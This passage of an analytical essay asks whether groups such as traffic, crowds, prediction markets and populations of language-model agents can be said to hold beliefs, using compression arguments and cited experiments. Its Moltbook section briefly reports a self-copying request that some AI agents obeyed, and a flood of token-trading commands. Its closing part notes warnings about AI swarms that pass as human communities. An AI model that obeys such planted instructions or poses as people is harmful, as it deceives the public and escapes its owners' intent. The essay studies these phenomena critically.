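Engineers have used automated cars to remove these waves. The traffic then returns to smooth flow after a disturbance, which might seem to strengthen the case for a collective goal. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama's experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, and controlled the speed of one of them once a wave had formed. They measured the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds.

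| What controlled the car | Speed variation with the wave (m/s) | Lowest variation under control (m/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with a target speed set by the researchers | 3.31 | 0.64 | −81% |
| A trained driver with a target speed set by an observer | 2.36 | 1.19 | −50% |
| A program that estimated the average speed itself | 3.85 | 1.74 | −55% |

In a wave, drivers speed up to close a gap and then have to brake. The controlled car travels at roughly the average speed of the traffic, so it covers the same distance with less braking, and the cars behind it have fewer changes in speed to react to.

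The percentages compare the wave with the best period in a single run, so they probably overstate the usual effect. But there is good evidence that the controlled car caused the change. When the trained driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, the variation rose from 1.19 to 2.25 metres per second, almost its original level. In the first experiment, a target of 7.5 metres per second nearly eliminated the wave, and raising the target to 8 brought it back, because the target was then faster than the traffic.

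These experiments also test whether the wave has a goal, since Kenton and colleagues look for agents by intervening. If something wanted to go upstream, we would expect it to try another route when its usual one was blocked. The wave only shrank, and it reappeared when the control stopped. The track was still above the critical density and the drivers were still closing gaps, which is enough to predict the wave's return without supposing that it had been waiting for its chance.

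The traffic as a whole also didn't want to flow smoothly. Stern and colleagues had told the other drivers to concentrate on catching up with the car in front, so that they wouldn't smooth out the wave themselves. Only one car was acting to smooth the flow. If we say that the 21 cars wanted smooth flow, we can't predict what will happen when that one car changes its behaviour, but we can predict it easily if we describe that car and its target speed.

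The goal doesn't clearly belong to the car either. The first program holds whatever speed people give it if the gap ahead is safe, and slows down otherwise. That rule fully describes the program, which would have kept 8 metres per second as its target even though this brought the wave back. It was the researchers who wanted smooth traffic. The program that set its own target comes closer to having a belief, because it uses the car's recent speeds to estimate how fast the traffic is going, and it can be wrong. But that belief would belong to one car rather than to the traffic as a whole.

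Evidence from public roads is more limited. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, put one automated car into rush-hour traffic on a four-lane motorway near Nashville. The variance in speed over the 1.4 km behind the car was half that in front. The effect was strongest within 400 metres, and waves began to reappear at about 600 metres. Jam-absorption driving is a related method in which a car leaves extra space before it reaches a wave. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) reports that nobody had yet tested it in the field.

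Hayat and colleagues' car was one of 100 that Lee and colleagues ran on the same motorway that week. A central program, the Speed Planner, collected traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars. This fleet is a much better candidate for having beliefs than the wave is. One of its data sources was about three minutes out of date, and in that time a wave moving at 15 to 20 km/h travels 750 metres to a kilometre. If the program hadn't corrected for the delay, an observer who took the fleet to believe that the jam was still where it had been three minutes earlier could have predicted that the cars would slow down in the wrong place.

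But we can attribute that belief to the Speed Planner alone and add that the cars follow its targets when it is safe. The fleet is then like the committee that always goes along with its chair. Lee and colleagues also note that the planner could pursue any objective, and that they chose efficient traffic flow. A different objective would have changed what the fleet did but not the physics of the wave.

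### A crowd that moves in circles

Very dense crowds also form patterns that nobody in them intends. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four different years. More than 5,000 people pack into a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. In the hour before the opening, the density rises steadily to about six people per square metre and reaches nine in places.

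Once the density passed about four people per square metre, groups of several hundred began to move together. People followed roughly circular paths, going round about once every 18 seconds. No music or signal had that rhythm, and it is much slower than any movement of a human body. Clockwise and anticlockwise motion were equally common. Nobody seemed to be pushing on purpose, and people in the densest parts were trying to protect themselves.

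Gu and colleagues explain this with a model that treats the crowd as a single moving mass. If u is how far the crowd has moved from its resting position and v is its velocity, then

dv/dt = −γv + p − ku.

The first term is friction, and the last is the push back from the walls and from other bodies. The middle term, p, is the force that people exert against the ground with their feet. In a second equation, p fades if nothing sustains it, grows in the direction the crowd is already moving, and also turns away from that direction. In a dense enough crowd, the velocity keeps turning towards p while p keeps turning away from the velocity, so both keep rotating.

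The model predicts that the time for one circle should be proportional to the width of the space, which we could hardly work out from the crowd's supposed wishes. After the opening, security staff split the 23.1-metre-wide crowd into two parts, 10 and 9.1 metres wide. By this rule, the time should drop from 18 seconds to between seven and eight, and the two smaller crowds did oscillate correspondingly faster. Footage of the crowd at the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where a fatal crush followed, fits the same rule. Gu and colleagues suggest that organisers could watch for these oscillations, which a camera can detect while the movements are still small.

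The members' beliefs make no difference at this scale. The four crowds met in sun and in rain, before and after the pandemic, and moved in the same way each time. The researchers say that p reflects how people think as well as how they move, so the model keeps some psychology, but it reduces it to a few numbers that are the same for everyone. Describing what thousands of people believed would take far more bits, and saying that the crowd wanted to go round in circles wouldn't let us predict how fast it would go or at what density it would start.

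The model can't predict that, a few seconds before the festival opens, everyone in the same crowd stops moving and holds up a red handkerchief. To predict this, we need to know that people believe the festival is about to open and that they know the custom. Saying "everyone there believes it" is about as short as attributing the belief to the crowd, and it also predicts that a tourist who doesn't know the custom will be late. So attributing beliefs helps us predict some of the crowd's behaviour, but here the beliefs are the members' own.

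### Evacuations

People leaving a building have goals that matter to the result, because each of them is trying to reach an exit. Engineers usually model this by describing how each person responds to each of the others. In the best-known model of this kind, which Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, person i accelerates according to

dvᵢ/dt = (vᵢ* − vᵢ)/τ + Σ fᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢw.

Here vᵢ* is the velocity the person wants, usually towards an exit, and τ is the time they take to reach that velocity. The forces fᵢⱼ keep them away from other people, and fᵢw keep them away from walls.

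This is a member-level description that gives each person a goal. It needs no goal for the crowd, and it can predict results that nobody wants. For example, if too many people head for one door, they press against one another and block it. An observer who said only that the crowd wanted to get out would have to list the blockage as an exception.

Even when a false rumour spreads through a crowd, attributing a belief to the whole crowd may compress its behaviour less than describing who heard the rumour. Suppose 200 people have to leave a hall with two doors, and 150 of them hear, wrongly, that the west door is locked. The other 50 are standing near that door and don't hear the rumour. A record of which door each person uses takes 200 bits. Saying that the crowd believes the west door is locked takes perhaps 30 bits, but correcting the prediction for the roughly 50 people it gets wrong adds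 162, for a total of 192. A second description says that people who heard the rumour go east and everyone else uses the nearest door. If this takes 60 bits to state and is wrong 4% of the time, the total is only 108. Both descriptions are allowed to use a list of who heard the rumour and where they stood. If all 200 people had heard it, the two descriptions would have made the same predictions, and the group-level one might have been slightly shorter, but it would only have summarised what each person believed.

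Gu and colleagues accept that models like Helbing and Molnár's accurately predict people's paths in small groups, but consider it an open question which of these models, if any, explains how massive crowds move. It therefore seems reasonable to predict movement from people's goals while they can still choose where to walk, and from the physics of the whole crowd once they can't. An evacuation could go from the first situation to the second in a few minutes if people kept arriving at a blocked door.

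### What does a prediction market do with its price?

A prediction market is harder to classify. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, such as a party winning an election, and nothing if it doesn't. When the contract costs 60 cents, people often say the market thinks the event has a 60% chance.

There is more to this than a figure of speech. Suppose that trader i has wealth wᵢ, thinks the event has probability bᵢ, and bets so as to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. At a price of p, the best number of contracts for them to buy is

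wᵢ(bᵢ − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where a negative number means that they sell. For every buyer there has to be a seller, so these numbers must add up to zero. It follows that

p = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The price is the average of the traders' opinions, weighted by their wealth. If Anna has $600 and thinks the chance is 80%, and Ben has $400 and thinks it is 30%, the price is 60 cents.

If the event happens, Anna ends up with $800 and Ben with $200. If they then bet on another event of the same kind without changing their minds, the price is 70 cents, because Anna now has more of the money. A single person who had started out thinking there was a 60% chance that Anna's view was right and a 40% chance that Ben's was would, by Bayes' rule, also have raised their estimate of the event's chance from 60% to 70%. The price has changed just as a rational person's belief would, although neither trader learned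 anything or ever thought that the chance was 60% or 70%. Real traders don't all bet like this, so real prices follow Bayes' rule only roughly.

The price is also much shorter than a description of the market's members. If a market has 1,000 traders, and it takes ten bits to record each trader's wealth and ten more to record their opinion, describing them all takes 20,000 bits, and that doesn't yet include a prediction. The price gives a forecast in a few bits. But "the price is 60 cents" is just as short as "the market believes that the chance is 60%". To show that the description in terms of belief is better, we would have to find something that we can predict from it but not from the price.

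An accurate price isn't enough to show that describing the market as a believer compresses its behaviour. If an event happens after the market has priced it at 90 cents, we can use the price to record the result in 0.15 bits instead of one. Over many events this could save many bits, but it shortens a record of the events, such as elections, and not a record of what the market does. A barometer shortens a record of the weather in the same way.

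We would need behaviour that depends on the price, and the market itself has very little. It pays out when an event happens, whatever the price was beforehand. The traders respond to the price, but only because they disagree with it. In the formula above, someone whose opinion equals the price buys nothing. So the trades express the traders' beliefs, not the market's. Some markets do use a program that offers to buy and sell at the current price. But the program follows a formula that raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale, and this formula describes its trades without mentioning beliefs.

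A good prediction market therefore fails List and Pettit's condition that a group agent must be able to act. It does respond to facts, and it is fairly consistent because traders can make a safe profit whenever related contracts have conflicting prices. The same question arises about markets where algorithms make most of the trades, but these cases are more disputed because the trades themselves move large amounts of money.

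An organisation that acts on a market's price can supply the missing actions. Suppose that a firm runs a market among its staff on whether a product will be ready by June, and stops its advertising whenever the price falls below 40 cents. That one rule describes what the firm does, and talking about belief wouldn't make the description shorter. But the firm might also use the price to decide when to hire, how many parts to order, which warehouses to rent and what to tell investors. If each of the five decisions needs its own 40-bit rule, the list takes 200 bits. Saying that the firm believes what the price implies, and wants to avoid paying for a product that isn't ready, might give the same predictions in 120 bits. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed something similar for governments, which would adopt a policy when markets predicted that it would raise an agreed measure of welfare.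 In both cases the belief would belong to the firm or the government, which would use the market to form it.

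## Experiments on groups of language models: what does the group level add?

Groups of language models are easier to study than firms or festival crowds because a researcher can run fifty copies of one model as separate agents, record every message, and then rerun them without letting them communicate. Several researchers have used such groups to ask whether interacting agents form more than a collection of individuals, some using measures from information theory.

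### Information that only the group carries

Synergy is information about the future that a group's members carry jointly and that none of them carries separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain it using partial information decomposition, a method for dividing up what several sources reveal about a target. For two agents, X₁ and X₂, and a later outcome Y,

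I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The left-hand side is the number of bits we save in describing the outcome by knowing both agents' behaviour. Redundant information is available from either agent alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

The standard example is "exclusive or". Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to post 0 or 1, and a program raises an alarm in the next round if their posts differ.

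| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Alarm in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Someone who sees only one agent's post still has to give the alarm a 50% chance, so each post alone gives zero bits of information about the alarm. The two posts together show whether it will go off, which is one bit of information, all of it synergistic. If agent 2 always copied agent 1, and the alarm went off whenever they posted 1, either post would give the whole bit and the information would be redundant.

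Synergy therefore shows that an observer who studied the agents one at a time would miss some group-level structure, but this structure isn't the same as belief. A staircase light can be wired so that it is on only when the switches at the top and bottom are in different positions. The two switches then carry one bit of synergy about the light, but that is no reason to say the staircase has beliefs. A group could also have a belief without synergy. If a court's three judges always agreed, we could learn the court's view from any one of them.

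Synergy is also hard to measure. The equation has four unknown parts, but the data determine only three quantities, so researchers must choose a definition of redundancy. These definitions sometimes disagree. The number of parts also grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more. In larger groups, researchers often measure pairs of agents instead.

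### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the sum overshoots the target and then undershoots it, so it helps if they react differently.

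The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and asked each agent to consider what roles the others might be playing and to complement them.

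Riedl used two main tests. One measured how much synergy each pair of agents' guesses carried about the same pair's next guesses. The other took the group's error V, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target, and calculated

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

This score is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each individual guess. Redundancy lowers the score because the formula subtracts shared information once for each agent that carries it. If ten identical agents carry the same bit, the formula subtracts that bit ten times.

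Short records make synergy look larger than it is, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own record. Some shuffles swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles, and others disrupted the timing. Riedl also simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint, and checked whether the real groups showed more synergy than the simulated ones.

About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy between pairs (37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt). On the group-error test, only about 3.5% of groups had significant results, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the threshold Riedl used, although the groups taken together gave a highly significant result. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and used the mechanical agents as the baseline, only groups with the third prompt still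 showed synergy between pairs. So there is fairly good evidence of some joint structure in these groups, but it is less clear which prompts produce it.

The third prompt had a clearer effect on stability. With it, the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error, but with the other prompts they gave almost no information about it. Even with the third prompt, the third agent's guesses added little to those of the best pair, and Riedl thinks the agents were mainly aligning with the feedback they all received. The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups found the target.

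The game itself makes synergy likely, because the feedback depends on the sum of the guesses, much as the alarm depends on both posts. Each agent responds only to its instructions, its own past guesses and the feedback. A description of the ten agents and the rule for adding their guesses therefore covers everything that affects the result except chance, without mentioning what the group believes. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises in very simple systems.

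*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people at the same game, in groups of 2 to 17. Human groups got faster over repeated games, while most groups of models barely improved. When players learned the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, and groups of models about 139%, so the models kept overshooting. In large groups, 19% of the people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left the others with fewer changing guesses to adjust to. None of the models did this. Maini and colleagues didn't measure synergy, and they used different models and prompts from Riedl, so their results don't contradict Riedl's. But the results give some reason to doubt that groups of models divide up the work as people do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer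 ones may do better.

### A convention that nobody chose

Other experiments test whether a population can agree on a name for something when its members meet only in pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this "naming game" with 24 copies of a model (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five meetings. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a population, but every population settled on one letter.

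The researchers then offered only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose them about equally often, yet populations settled on M far more often than Q. To test how stable these conventions were, they started some populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Runs ending in M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
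|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call the preference for M a collective bias. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. For the other models, chance is not a plausible explanation. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, and the Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents.

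The bias is absent from an agent's first choice and comes from how individual agents respond to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after one success and switched 97.3% of the time after one failure. After two failures, agents favoured M. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, M's overall share had risen to 56%. Successes with M then became more common, so more agents repeated it.

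If an observer says that the population believed the right letter was Q until a minority persuaded it otherwise, they still have to state separately how large a minority it takes for each model and each letter. We can work out those thresholds by simulating the agents' responses.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the models were only repeating what they had read about such games. They showed the prompt to 14 models, most of which identified a coordination game and gave the textbook advice to stick with a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked described a game against one opponent. If agents had rigidly followed the textbook advice, different pairs would have become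 stuck on different letters. The advice also doesn't explain why M should win. This seems a good defence of the collective bias, but the dispute makes little difference to collective belief, because the habit belongs to the individual agent whether it came from a textbook or was worked out during the game.

### One rule for every member

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded such habits in a table, which gives the probability that a model would choose each of two words for each possible memory. Populations simulated by looking up these probabilities, without running the model, closely matched populations of real language-model agents. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories, so the table takes 6,825 bits if each memory needs one five-bit probability.

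The same table works for 24 agents or 10,000. Copies of one model can share a description, whereas each additional member of a committee needs a separate one. Member-level descriptions of copies are therefore unusually short, so a description of group belief is less likely to improve on them.

Two probabilities are sometimes nearly enough to predict whether a group of language models will agree on a word. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposes a word and another decides whether to accept it. The listener accepts a word already on its list with probability π and a new word with probability φ. With two words in play, the theory predicts that the population will move towards agreement if 3π − 2φ > 1. One model easily met this condition at its least random setting, with π about 0.75 and φ close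 to zero, but its 150 agents still hadn't agreed after 175,000 meetings. They had collected more than thirty words each, so π and φ left out something that affected whether they agreed.

A description of the members may also have to include who meets whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents. In one case, 10,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he". "She" won every time when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours, although the agents followed the same rule. Knowing that each agent has four random neighbours may be enough to predict the winner, but to reproduce who said what we would also need the actual links, which take about 230,000 bits to list for 10,000 agents.

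Passaro and colleagues also studied networks in which a few agents, called hubs, have many more neighbours than the rest. Typically, a committed minority of 3% could overturn a convention if its members were hubs, but it took 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest neighbours. The effect of a minority therefore depends on where its members are as well as how many there are, and an observer who tracked only the group's overall division of opinion would often fail to predict a change.

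Agents can also agree by luck. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had GPT-4o agents choose between the names "Dog" and "Cat". With eight agents the winner varied from run to run, while with 800 "Cat" won consistently. Tanaka explains this with a model in which one agent's random choice becomes evidence for the next. Early random choices can decide the result in a small population, but they average out in a large one, so even a weak bias wins. Agreement in a small group is therefore poor evidence that the group has weighed the options.

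Coordination that looks deliberate can have an equally simple source. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports a replication of an experiment in which agents used a memory store without being told it was shared. When an agent saw entries by another agent in a list, it went on to read at least one of them in 213 of 215 simulated worlds in the original study and 280 of 286 in the replication. The replication confirmed the main effect, although one result was 28 percentage points lower. Each agent habitually reads whatever appears on a list, and the paper doesn't claim that the agents meant to coordinate.

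### A group that remembers

The best candidate for a useful group-level variable comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave populations of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent sees what all the others currently think and states its own opinion, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the share of agents who hold opinion A minus the share who hold opinion B. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tried, the probability that an agent chooses A was close to

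P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how much they favour A regardless of what the others choose. These two fitted numbers and the current value of m therefore predict each agent's choice.

The population settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If h is zero and β is 1.5, m settles at about 0.86 or −0.86. Two populations with identical members can then hold opposite opinions, each with about 93% support, depending on where they started. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated this by adding 35 stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later removing them. On one question, about gender self-identification, the population kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left, even though no remaining agent could remember them.

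We need to know m to predict such a population, so m describes a real pattern. But each agent sees everyone's opinions, so m is also an input to each agent. The rule that agents follow the majority they see also uses m, and stating it takes no more bits than describing the group's state. De Marzo and colleagues compare the effect to a piece of iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. Calling m a belief would not improve predictions about the iron or the agents.

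### Copies behave alike without talking

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because copies of one model share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so tend to behave alike even if they never interact. Their joint behaviour then compresses well without attributing a belief to the group. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that more than 20 models could coordinate without communicating, often as well as people or better. The models used focal points, which are options that stand out, such as the main station when two people are trying to find each other in a city.

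Suppose that each copy of a model answers yes to a question 90% of the time when asked alone. Fifty copies will then mostly agree, and an observer might say that the group believes the answer is yes. If a headline then leads every copy to answer no, the group will seem to have changed its mind, although its members learned nothing from one another. To control for this, an investigator should give the same questions and headlines to copies that can't communicate, and count only the bits that a description of the interacting group saves beyond a description of the isolated copies. Synergy is less vulnerable to this problem because, as Riedl and Rosas point out, perfectly synchronised copies can carry only redundant information.

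Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) used such controls in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about how to spend a budget and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The agents completed a short, unrelated personality questionnaire before and after talking. Summed across five traits, the changes in their answers were about 0.92 points larger than those of agents who had the same briefs but didn't talk. A second budget problem gave almost the same figure.

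However, agents that wrote alone for the same number of steps also shifted, by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those that did nothing. At least three-quarters of the apparent effect of talking therefore occurred without a partner, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. The measure also ignores direction, so a large shift doesn't mean the agents moved towards a common view.

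Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a whole interacting population as one observation. Fifty agents that have influenced one another don't provide fifty independent pieces of evidence about how such groups behave, so researchers need to run several populations.

### Fifty agents and 10,000 posts

To compare what each level of description can add, suppose that 50 copies of a model, arranged in a ring, each post yes or no 200 times. A bit map recording every post takes 10,000 bits. One description gives only the agents' shared 90% leaning towards yes. Another gives a rule that each agent copies what most of its neighbours last posted. A third uses a variable for the state of the whole group, which is yes or no in each round, and predicts that every agent will post that answer.

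| Description | Bits to state it | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit map | 0 | none | 10,000 |
| Shared leaning | very few | 10% | about 4,690 |
| Local copying rule | 80 | 5% | about 2,944 |
| Group state | 300 | 4% | about 2,723 |

The group-state description is the shortest, saving 7,277 bits over the bit map. The shared leaning accounts for 5,310 of those bits, and if isolated copies have the same leaning, that part of the saving doesn't depend on the group. The copying rule saves another 1,746 bits. Only the remaining 221 bits, about 3% of the total saving, come from describing the group as a whole.

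That lead would be larger if the network were less regular. If each agent copied two others chosen at random, listing who copies whom would take about 510 bits, and the copying rule's total would rise to about 3,454. But if all the agents could see a running tally of the posts, a rule that each agent follows the tally might predict the posts as well as the group state does and take fewer bits to describe.

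Calling the variable "what the group believes" doesn't change any of these totals. The word would help only if the same variable also predicted other kinds of behaviour. Suppose the agents make 2,000 choices between sharing links that support a claim and links that oppose it. An observer assumes the group believes the claim whenever its state is yes, and predicts 90% of the choices correctly. Recording the exceptions then takes 938 bits, compared with 2,000 for recording each choice directly. But a rule that each agent shares links that agree with its own latest post might do just as well.

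To decide between these explanations, the investigator could look at the 400 posts that went against the group's state. If the agents who wrote them then shared links that matched their own posts, the rule about individual agents would be enough. If they shared links that matched the group's state, the group variable would predict something that their own posts don't. The investigator would still have to check that the agents weren't copying their neighbours' links or responding to the same headline.

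## Agent networks, bot campaigns and agent teams in use

Once AI agents are in use, an investigator can seldom rerun the group with its communication switched off, and often can't read the agents' instructions. Both problems are worst on open social networks, where the agents belong to many owners, and much smaller for small teams that researchers set up and record themselves.

### Do agents on Moltbook influence one another?

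Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums, while people are only supposed to watch. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that within days, agents appeared to found a religion and draft manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

If the agents were forming common views, what they read should affect what they write later. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in two ways. They split each agent's posts into successive batches and checked whether each batch was closer in meaning to the previous batch's popular posts than to its unpopular ones. They also checked whether an agent's posts became more similar to another agent's post after commenting on it. On average, they found neither effect. The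 results were similar when they shuffled the votes or replaced the post an agent had commented on with a random one from the same day.

So once an agent's earlier subjects are known, its votes and contacts add little information about its later posts. The agents seem to have posted in parallel, with little influence on one another. But these tests compare the general content of posts, so they could miss an agent that changed its opinion without changing its subject.

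*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more influence. Popular agents tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before, although an agent whose best post came early would show the same pattern even if it ignored votes. The evidence from complaints is stronger. In February, commands for a token-trading scheme flooded the site, and agents in unrelated forums objected. Of 886 posts in those forums that discussed the scheme, 305 complained about it. *MoltGraph* (2026) adds that in one forum, 97% of the comments by three busy agents preceded further comments by others on the same post, though a lively post would attract comments anyway. So agents do react to what they have just read, but there is little sign that it changes them for long. *MoltNet* also found that 65.6% of posts received no comments.

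The flood of trading commands also shows that a group's posts can compress very well without any shared belief. The commands made up 57% of the posts in that dataset and all had the same machine-readable format, so a template and a list of details would reproduce them.

Some forums seemed to develop an outlook of their own, and a rule about which agents join and leave explains much of this change without any agent learning from the others. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 42 forums and found that their vocabularies grew further apart over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in twelve of the forums and less alike in eight. But agents who stayed for at least ten weeks did not grow more alike. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen forum. Agents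 who fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average instead of 3.4.

The site as a whole also shows regularities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. As on human sites, activity was very unequal and interest in a post faded over time. These patterns are real, but like the speed of a traffic wave, they can be described without mentioning beliefs.

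### Who was posting?

Some of the agents' behaviour came directly from people. Ning Li reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened. If one person runs a hundred agents, the agents' agreement may reflect only what that person wants.

Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people steered the agents. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to check the site, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% were so irregular that Ning Li attributed their timing to people, and the rest fell in between.

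The second figure is doubtful. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post irregularly because another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests or its owner's laptop shut down. Ning Li's supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which irregular agents returned first. But owners had to log their agents in again, so the order of return may show only which owners were paying attention. We can conclude that people steered an unknown but probably large share of the activity, including most of the episodes that made the news.

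The main datasets overlap heavily because they all record the same site. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) built the largest public one, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, and Li, Han and colleagues used a later version of it.

| Study | Days covered | Posts | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning Li | 14 | 226,938 | 55,932 |
| Feng and colleagues | 33 | 1,044,201 | 148,335 |
| Gautam and colleagues | 78 | 2,615,098 | 175,886 |
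| Li, Han and colleagues | 100 | 3,105,136 | 179,062 |

Even these records have large gaps. Gautam and colleagues estimate that they captured fewer than 10% of the posts from the busiest day, and they have comments for only 24% of the posts that received any. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the agents' instructions and memory files are on their owners' computers. Nobody can therefore write out the best member-level description in full.

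The description would contain, roughly, each agent's model and instructions, its choice of forum, and its reactions to what it has just read. These seem to cover most of what researchers have measured. Nobody has calculated the description's length in bits, but I see no reason in these studies to attribute beliefs to Moltbook as a whole, though a small group of agents within it could be different.

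Meta bought the site in March 2026 (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Meta valued the site's registry, which ties each agent to a human owner, and let existing customers stay temporarily. The agents were still posting in May, and the archive grew by about 490,000 posts between mid-April and 6 May, or some 22,000 a day, close to its usual rate that spring. If researchers could use the registry, they could check whether agents that agree have the same owner.

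### Campaigns with an operator

Suppose a political consultant runs 300 accounts. Each morning the consultant picks one of eight slogans, and every account posts it. Over 100 days, a bit map that records each post separately takes 90,000 bits, at three bits per post. Recording only the daily slogan takes 300 bits and is enough to reproduce the whole record. "The swarm wants to spread today's slogan" and "the consultant wants to spread today's slogan" compress the record equally well.

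Adding the consultant's messages to the record breaks the tie. Given those messages, we need almost no further bits to describe the posts, so attributing a separate goal to the swarm would be redundant. The consultant's goal also helps to predict invoices, meetings with the client and the purchase of new accounts.

The consultant needn't believe the slogans either. If the accounts claim that a vaccine is dangerous, the consultant may believe only that frightened people will vote for the client. An observer who thought the swarm believed the claim would expect the accounts to drop it once good evidence refuted it, while someone who knew the consultant's view would expect them to drop it once it stopped winning votes.

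A post on Moltbook asked agents to write in a particular forum and to copy the request into all their future posts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) traces most of the posts to seven synchronised accounts, probably under one person's control, although the request seemed for a while to be spreading by itself. A few other agents obeyed the request, but there is no evidence that they passed it on, and they stopped when the seven accounts did. A description of those accounts and their schedule therefore covers nearly everything that happened.

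### When accounts adapt without instructions

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of a different kind of campaign, in which AI agents work together and adapt their behaviour to pass as human communities. There is still little field evidence about such swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, treats them as a plausible near-future development.

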